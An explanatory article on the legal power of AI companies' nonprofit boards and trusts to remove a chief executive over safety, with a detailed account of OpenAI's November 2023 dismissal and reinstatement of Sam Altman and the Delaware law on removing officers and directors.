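# Can the nonprofit board of an AI company remove its chief executive over safety?

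## Who oversees the chief executive of an AI company

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and most of them are governed like ordinary corporations. Investors own the company and elect its board of directors, and the board hires a chief executive to run it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each added another body to this structure. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Both bodies are meant to protect a public mission, roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity, when it conflicts with investors' returns.

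The board's power to remove a chief executive matters because chief executives make many of the decisions about safety. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in makes the final decision on whether a new model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the nonprofit's board can order a halt. The nonprofit's board has tried to remove a chief executive once. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but four days later he was set to return.

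### Directors and officers

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Stockholders cannot give the managers orders, because only the board has the authority to run the business, according to the corporate law textbook on Open Casebook. A single director does not have that authority either. The board acts by vote, normally by a majority of the directors present at a meeting that more than half of the board attends.

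A company's officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run it from day to day. The board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set the terms on which officers hold their posts, and in most companies the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive.

Chief executives usually sit on the board as well. The practical argument for this is that it puts the person who knows most about the company in the room when the directors decide. But it also means that the board's main source of information, who holds one of its votes, is the person it is supposed to supervise. Altman has held both positions at OpenAI for years; OpenAI (2019) already listed him in both when it published its new structure.

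Firing a chief executive and removing them from the board are therefore separate acts, and different people may have to perform them. In an ordinary company, the directors can fire the chief executive, but only stockholders can remove a director. By default, a majority of the voting shares can do so with or without cause. Where one class of shares elects a particular director, the holders of that class vote on a removal without cause. A chief executive who is fired can therefore remain a director and keep voting at board meetings.

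A nonprofit has no stockholders, and Delaware law gives their role to its "members". According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), OpenAI's members were its directors, and only they could elect and remove one another. The same people could therefore dismiss the chief executive and remove him from the board, and in November 2023 they did both in a single video call.

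### To whom the directors answer

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model early, but several directors think this would endanger the public. What those directors may argue, and what happens to them afterwards, depends on the kind of organisation they govern.

In an ordinary company, directors who want to remove a chief executive over safety have to make the argument in terms of money. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) summarises the Delaware rule that directors may weigh other people's interests only as far as doing so serves the stockholders financially. A director can warn of lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator's response, but harm to strangers that will never cost the company money is not by itself a reason to act. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it listed what keeps directors focused on stockholders'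 financial interests: stockholders elect and remove them and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty (the legal obligation to act with care and loyalty), and companies often pay them in stock.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its directors must also consider other people's interests. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A PBC director can therefore object to the early release simply because it might hurt people. A Delaware court did not rule on these duties until July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the decision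 as confirming that PBC directors' duties have a different purpose from those of directors at ordinary corporations.

Stockholders still elect the directors of a PBC, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how the directors balance stockholder and public interests. The public cannot vote or sue, even though the board must weigh its interests. Anthropic, already a PBC in 2023, said it wanted more than the PBC form because the form permits directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it.

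When an AI company's parent is a charity, the parent has no owners, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. The directors commonly choose their own successors, and the state attorney general, not an investor, oversees them. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that charities may create for-profit subsidiaries and often do so to raise capital that donors would never supply. If the charity keeps control of the subsidiary, investors can own a large part of the business and still have no vote on who runs it. If the charity's directors thought an early release was dangerous, they could stop it on the grounds that it conflicted with the mission. Under the terms OpenAI set in 2019, investors had agreed in advance that the mission came before their returns.

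Anthropic's arrangement uses a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and Delaware allows one if the goal is attainable. Because no beneficiary can sue, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that goal. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, calls this person the "enforcer". The trust's terms can appoint one, and if they don't, a court can. At Anthropic, the company itself can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Those three lawyers helped design the arrangement as the company's outside counsel.

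Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does a similar job to a nonprofit board, though it is not one. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, currently four of seven. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a nonprofit hospital fills its board.

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in two important ways. Its trustees choose the directors who employ the chief executive, so they have only indirect power over the executive. Their stated purpose also requires them to see that the company balances investors' financial interests against its mission and the people it affects. The nonprofit that ran OpenAI in 2023 had no such duty to investors.

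Most other large AI developers have no such arrangement. The chief executives of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, answer to boards that stockholders elect. Fried and Reiter looked across industries for companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission can override investors with sharply opposed interests, and found three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Many other firms come close. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have owners with a mission but no outside investors to override. A foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but its mission mostly aligns with its investors' interests.

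Fried and Reiter do not regret this rarity. They call guardians of this type "agents without principals" because nobody elects them and no bonus can reward them for serving humanity well. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter also worry that they may act rashly, hurting investors and setting back their own mission. They count OpenAI's 2023 attempt to dismiss Altman as an example. Even a reader who doubts that example can accept the general point that a strong power to dismiss can be used badly.

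### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a research laboratory that would try to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and donors pledged $1 billion. The founders thought a leading laboratory should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and the nonprofit form suited them because they had no products or investors.

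The nonprofit raised far less, $137 million in cash along with discounts and credits for computing, according to OpenAI (2024). Its researchers had come to believe that progress depended on ever larger amounts of computing power. By 2019 they estimated that building artificial general intelligence (in OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) would cost around $10 billion, more than donations would cover.

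OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. Their returns were capped at a fixed multiple of what they put in. For the first investors the cap was 100 times, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

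OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control of the for-profit subsidiaries through a company that the nonprofit owned. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which the general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money. It also managed OpenAI Global LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake. By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI Global and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

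OpenAI presented the arrangement as a way to keep the mission first, and its documents support that description. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns, even if they lost everything. OpenAI advised them in the documents to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

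OpenAI also had a tax reason to keep its nonprofit in control. A charity that puts its work into a partnership with investors can endanger its tax exemption if it loses control of that work. Aprill and colleagues cite a case about a Texas hospital system in which a federal appeals court presumed that a partnership serves charitable ends when the nonprofit retains control. They describe OpenAI's structure as painstakingly built to protect its exempt status. OpenAI therefore could not easily have dropped nonprofit control, even if its investors had asked.

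OpenAI's nonprofit board had eight members in March 2019, three of them employees: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. By November 2023 those three remained, but the number of outsiders had fallen from five to three, so six people controlled a business that investors were about to value at more than $80 billion. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

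### What counts as a successful removal

In a safety-based removal, the board dismisses a chief executive because it judges that the person's conduct makes the company's AI work unsafe, rather than for poor results, a scandal or a personal quarrel. That conduct can include keeping safety problems from the directors as well as launching a product recklessly. Directors who don't know about safety problems can't tell whether a launch is reckless, so a board could reasonably treat keeping them uninformed as a danger in itself. This makes the category hard to define precisely, and people still argue over whether OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 belongs in it.

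To be effective, a chief executive's removal must both last and change the conduct that prompted it. It fails if the executive is back within the week or if the successor carries on exactly as before. It arguably also fails if the executive and most of the researchers move to a rival and do the same work there, because the board has no authority over that work.

To remove a chief executive, a board needs enough votes under the company's governing documents to end the executive's employment and, where necessary, their board seat. It also needs a duty, or at least permission, to act on safety grounds. Permission is seldom the obstacle, because Delaware courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, a policy stated in the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*. But directors who have permission without a duty can also choose not to act.

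The board also needs enough information to judge the chief executive. Directors of an AI company are mostly part-timers with other careers, and much of what they hear about a model's risks comes from the executive whose conduct is in question. Based on public reports, Aprill and colleagues think the directors who dismissed Altman were worried that they were increasingly unable to supervise him or to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes.

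Finally, the people a company depends on have leverage over its board. After a vote to remove the chief executive, the company still needs researchers who will come to work, investors who will pay for the next round of computing and a supplier who will provide it. Any of them can refuse, which can make the directors reconsider without a vote or a lawsuit. Fried and Reiter summarise critics who expect guardians of a mission to yield to these groups and to founders. Aprill and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's documents had given the nonprofit's board control of every entity in the chain, but that Altman had gathered so much power inside the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board".

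## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, considered removing Altman for at least a year before he tried. He did not think it feasible while most of the other directors were on good terms with Altman. After three outside directors left during 2023, removing Altman required the votes of four of the six remaining directors, and Sutskever could count a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

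Sutskever gave this account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from the evidence presented there. The witnesses had interests of their own. The former directors were defending their votes, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

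### The case against Altman

Sutskever first talked to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had joined the board in 2021. She testified that the dismissal started with that conversation, in which he expressed serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Sutskever also talked to the other two independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The discussions went on in secret for weeks, according to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

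The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the directors a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chairman.

Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman sowed distrust among his executives but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both accounts can be true if she complained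 about Altman without ever wanting the board to remove him. She had complained as early as September 2022, when she wrote a list of criticisms, apparently for Altman himself, that described constant panic and shifting priorities.

Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati told him. For example, he wrote in the memo that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive and told Sutskever, who did not ask that executive about it. OpenAI's lawyer asked about several other people named in the memo. Sutskever said he had not spoken to them because "it didn't occur to me", and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people named.

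The independent directors had some evidence of their own. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever also disliked it, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave the board. According to trial evidence summarised in Field and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, Altman then told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that director denied saying so. The directors could check this claim by asking one another.

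### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call at about noon the next day, five to ten minutes before the decision took effect. Sutskever told Brockman about the decision on a separate call. Brockman was to lose his board seat but keep his job.

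OpenAI (2023) published a statement within the hour. The board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The board gave no example. It expressed confidence in Murati and said it expected "a seamless transition" while it searched for a permanent chief executive.

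Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, arguing that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He told the lawyers he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but said these were not among them.

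That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to start it. Under the proposal Sutskever described, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call that included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, in which Anthropic's side expressed both excitement and practical concerns. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. Toner testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended almost at once, which Sutskever attributed to practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

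Meanwhile, the directors were negotiating over Altman's return. By Saturday they had reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices for talks mediated by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati, still interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman.

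The board reportedly offered the chief executive's job to Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, but both turned it down. Late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, in place of Murati. In a second statement, they called Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and wrote that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella in a text that she was not putting her name on what seems to have been this statement.

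On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Murati was the first to sign. That morning she wrote to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that "we" were close to having the board resign, and he replied, "For real this time?" Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Once he changed sides, only three directors still supported the dismissal.

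The two sides reached a deal on the night of November 21, and Altman was chief executive again by the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

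The trial addressed how far Altman had dictated these terms. He testified that he had returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial*. If Altman helped choose the new directors, he had a say in who would supervise him and who would investigate him.

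### How the board carried out the dismissal

The directors hid their discussions from Altman because they thought he would stop them. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a self-deleting email, because he was afraid it would leak.

This is a good reason for not warning Altman weeks ahead, but it does not explain why the directors never heard his side. Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side. She said the directors also had not looked at the two men's personnel files or asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. Once the four had agreed, they could have suspended Altman and put the allegations to him before deciding. That would still have been risky, since he could have used the time to rally support,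 but he did so after the dismissal anyway, and the directors then had no completed inquiry to cite.

Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Two days after the dismissal, he was still asking Murati what the directors wanted from him. He offered to walk away if that would help, and asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". A hearing would have been the natural place to find out whether he had misled the directors or they had misunderstood him.

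OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, but the directors gave Microsoft hardly more warning than the public. They also gave it no explanation that it could repeat to its own investors.

The directors gave only a brief public explanation, partly because they did not expect to have to persuade anybody. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated the dismissal, found that the directors had expected it to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

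The directors were probably even more reluctant to explain their decision because much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge. A detailed statement might have revealed that she had informed on Altman, whose job she was taking. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. The directors therefore could not easily reveal their best evidence, and they could not get Murati to vouch for them.

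Murati blamed the directors for what followed. She had pressed them for a fuller justification, and she testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner blamed Murati, who had told the board she would serve as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner believed that Murati's own support was pivotal to legitimizing it, but said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome.

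They may both have been right. Murati knew more about the complaints than almost anyone else at the company, so her silence hurt the board, but the directors had announced her appointment before making sure she would defend Altman's dismissal. They also had no second candidate ready, so when she turned against the decision, they had to look for a chief executive over a weekend while negotiating with the one they had fired.

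Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters", although he had thought about dismissing Altman for a year and the directors had discussed it for weeks. The directors spent most of that time deciding whether to remove him, and much less considering what would happen immediately afterward.

### Whether it was a dismissal over safety

The directors who voted for the dismissal have never attributed it to a single event. Toner testified that the "pattern of behavior" they cited concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a podcast interview in which she had earlier given much the same account. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and of repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. Some of the examples, such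 as Altman's interest in an OpenAI startup fund, had little to do with AI safety.

One episode concerned safety directly. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without this review in November 2023, the same month the directors fired Altman, and that Altman told them the model did not need it.

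The evidence behind this complaint looked weak after Sutskever's deposition. In his memo, he had accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought a review was needed. In the deposition, he admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He had taken Murati's word and had not asked Kwon.

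Murati's own testimony strengthened the complaint by giving the jury a first-hand accusation about a safety procedure; Sutskever had been able to offer only a second-hand one. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, which was incorrect. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

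Altman was accused of misrepresenting whether a review of GPT-4 Turbo was necessary, not of releasing a model that had hurt anyone. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that, assuming the facts were as Musk's lawyers alleged, a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was not there to establish the facts. But his reasoning is sound, because directors who learn only after a release that a review did not happen have lost their chance to act on what it would have found.

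Murati's text messages suggest that some of the directors were also thinking about AI well beyond GPT-4 Turbo. During the negotiations she told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). This was her description of their views, written under great strain, but it fits McCauley's testimony that the directors had growing doubts about their oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

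Other evidence points to a quarrel among executives. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". On the Sunday after the dismissal, Kevin Scott wrote to colleagues at Microsoft that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", in an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October, and Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But a quarrel among executives explains only Sutskever's vote, because the other three directors who voted for the dismissal, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, did not work for Altman.

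Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. He also said the board supported him in continuing to commercialise OpenAI's models. This gives his denial some support, because directors who mainly wanted to keep the company's products from the public would have been unlikely to agree to that. But Shear had only just arrived, and he denied only a specific disagreement. A board can stop trusting a chief executive's statements about safety without disagreeing with him over any particular model.

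Press reports on November 22 attributed Altman's dismissal to researchers' warnings to the board about Q*, a secret project to develop mathematical reasoning. The reasons Toner and McCauley later gave under oath concerned Altman's conduct over a much longer period, and WilmerHale found that concern about the pace of development had not prompted the decision.

The testimony suggests that the directors fired Altman because they thought he was dishonest with them, and that they found this intolerable partly because of what OpenAI was building. Toner said he had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products. If keeping directors uninformed about safety counts as unsafe conduct, this was partly a safety-based removal, though the directors were not trying to stop a model they believed to be dangerous. Their statement of November 17 did not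 mention safety, so employees who might have cared about a skipped review had no way of knowing that it was among the complaints.

### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings.

According to the summary, the cause was "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also criticised the process because the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner and Sutskever later confirmed most of this under oath.

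The lawyers criticised the directors less than the headlines implied. They concluded that the board's statement of November 17 had accurately described its decision and reasons, and so accepted that the directors had acted out of concern about Altman's candour. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the summary contains no finding on whether Altman had been candid, which the investigation might have been expected to settle.

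WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). The two findings are compatible because most dismissals of chief executives are matters of judgement, not necessity. The second finding meant that the new directors were free to keep Altman, not that the old ones had been wrong to fire him.

The finding on product safety is harder to reconcile with the trial testimony about the Deployment Safety Board. WilmerHale may have examined that episode and thought it minor, or may have treated it as a matter of trust because the complaint was about what Altman had said. The published summary is too short to settle this, but a full report might have done so.

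Sources disagree on whether a full report exists. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. OpenAI said in its summary that WilmerHale had briefed the special committee several times, but did not mention a written document. Farrow and Marantz reported in 2026 that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed his account.

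Zilis, one of the three directors who had left in 2023, testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened concerned her "more … than anything else". She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral critic. Still, the review's independence is a fair question. The lawyers questioning Sutskever linked the hiring of WilmerHale to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

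Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary. His exclusion from it, the one formal limit that the November deal had placed on him, had lasted less than four months. Three new directors joined with him, and the board created a whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added committees. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Murati, who has also left OpenAI, testified that after his return Altman still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

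## The legal power to dismiss, and the votes it takes

WilmerHale criticised how OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but accepted that they had the authority to do it. They did not have to prove misconduct, warn him or ask the investors. The directors needed four votes out of six. Delaware law and OpenAI's bylaws let them vote in secret.

### Where the board's power comes from

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code gives the board authority to run a company, and only the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation can assign that authority elsewhere. The certificate, often called the charter, is the founding document a company files with the state, and it overrides the bylaws. Under section 142(b), a company chooses its officers as its bylaws prescribe or its board determines. The section mentions the removal of officers but doesn't specify who has that power.

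A dispute over Westech Capital, a Texas financial company, led a court to fill part of this gap. In July 2014 John Gorman, who could vote most of Westech's shares, used his votes to add a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. He then relied on it to remove the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and take the job himself. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, struck the bylaw down. Noble (2015), in *Gorman v. Salamone*, reasoned that stockholders can write bylaws about how a board makes its decisions, but cannot use them to make the decisions themselves. Choosing who runs the company is one of the most important of those decisions.

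The same court reached a similar result in a case involving TradingScreen, where holders of most of the common stock had signed a document replacing the chief executive. The bylaws gave that power to the board, so the court held the document "ineffective", according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Written Consent* (2018). Founders who want stockholders to have this power can put it in the certificate of incorporation, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*.

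The board can dismiss its chief executive without cause. OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, which it filed with California's charity regulator alongside its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), provide that officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which may remove them "with or without cause". The directors' fiduciary duties still apply to how they reach the decision, but the board could dismiss Altman without proving that he had lied.

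An employment contract usually affects how much a dismissal costs, not whether the board can order it. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a removed officer keeps any rights under a contract, and in practice those are mostly rights to money. If a contract promises a chief executive two years' pay after a dismissal without cause, the board can still dismiss the executive that day and argue about the pay later. Courts very rarely order a company to keep an executive it no longer wants. A board that dismisses an executive over safety should probably expect to pay, because contracts tend to define cause narrowly, as fraud or a serious crime, and a loss of trust would seldom qualify.

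### Removing a director

Section 141(k) lets stockholders remove directors without cause, with two exceptions. If a board has staggered terms, stockholders can remove its members only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. The second exception is for companies whose voting rules let a minority of stockholders pool their votes behind one director.

A company cannot otherwise use its bylaws to protect directors from removal. The bylaws of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, let stockholders remove a director only for cause and with two thirds of the votes. Nutrisystem dropped the cause requirement after a court ruled in 2015 against a similar bylaw at another company. The Court of Chancery then struck down the two-thirds requirement, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017).

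The rule for the board's own decisions is looser, because Section 141(b) allows bylaws to require the votes of more than a majority of the directors. A company can therefore make its chief executive harder to dismiss than the directors who oversee them. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it began to require the votes of two thirds of its for-profit company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive.

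Some companies tie a board seat to the chief executive's job, though OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did not. Westech's bylaws did, so Salamone would have lost both positions if his dismissal had been valid.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a nonstock corporation under Delaware law. Section 141(j) applies the ordinary rules about boards to these corporations, substituting "members" for "stockholders", and Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) does the same for most of the rest of corporate law. A nonstock corporation also has more freedom to depart from the ordinary rules in its certificate of incorporation. Nobody outside OpenAI's board had the power to vote its directors out, whereas a hospital or a club might have hundreds of members who can do so.

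### Meetings, notice and written consent

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws kept Delaware's default rule that a majority of the directors present decides, as long as more than half of the board attends. If all six directors had attended a meeting in November 2023, dismissing Altman would have taken four votes, and an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against. If only four had attended, three votes would have been enough. If three had stayed away, the board could not have met.

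At a Westech board call in February 2015, three of the five directors voted to adjourn before a motion to dismiss Salamone could come to a vote. The other two, Gorman and an ally, then reconvened on another line and voted to dismiss Salamone, but two of five directors are not a quorum under the default rule.

Directors who plan to dismiss a chief executive usually want to keep the plan from that person, who is often a director too. Delaware law lets them do so if they act at a regular board meeting. Eldon Klaassen founded the software company Allegro and was its chief executive and majority common stockholder. In October 2012 the other four directors decided to replace him. They didn't tell him because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees. At the regular meeting on November 1 they asked him to leave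 the room, called him back, told him their decision and voted. Klaassen abstained.

Jacobs (2014) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* that directors are not entitled to notice of a regular meeting or its agenda. A special meeting, however, is unlawful unless every director has had due notice.

Klaassen also complained that the directors had lied to him about why the company's lawyer was attending. The court did not approve of deception, but held that it would make a dismissal at most voidable, so a judge could set it aside but would not have to. Klaassen had lost his chance to challenge the dismissal by helping his successor settle in and negotiating a consulting job under him. A chief executive who wants to fight a dismissal therefore has to object promptly.

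Directors can also act without meeting, by signing a written consent. Section 141(f) requires every director to sign, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block this method by refusing. Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) does not require unanimity. Unless the certificate forbids it, stockholders or members with enough votes to win at a full meeting can act by signing a document, without prior notice to the others.

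### How four OpenAI directors could act in secret

OpenAI's directors could use both rules because they were also its members. As directors, they needed either everyone's signature or a meeting to act. Two directors could call a special meeting, but they had to give the others 48 hours' notice by phone or email. The notice only had to state the date, place and time, but Altman would probably have guessed the purpose of a sudden meeting. As members, they could remove a director with signatures from a majority.

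A majority could therefore dismiss Altman without a meeting, in two steps. Four of the six members would first sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Under the bylaws, anyone who stops being a director immediately stops being a member too. The four signers would then be the whole board, so they could act unanimously as directors and sign a second consent dismissing Altman as chief executive and appointing Mira Murati.

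This fits what is known about the dismissal. The four directors signed a document on Thursday, and the decision took effect on Friday. Section 141(f) permits such a delay, of up to 60 days, and lets any director withdraw a consent before it takes effect. The use of written consent would also explain why Brockman lost his board seat but was to keep his job, since the board could not act that way without him while he was a director. The directors had other reasons to remove him, though, since Sutskever had written a memo against him too.

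Some accounts describe a vote or a meeting instead. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the board voted on November 16, and Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, the board's chairman, did not know about the meeting to dismiss Altman. Leaving Brockman out would have been a serious legal mistake if the directors had relied on a special meeting, but written consents did not require them to tell him.

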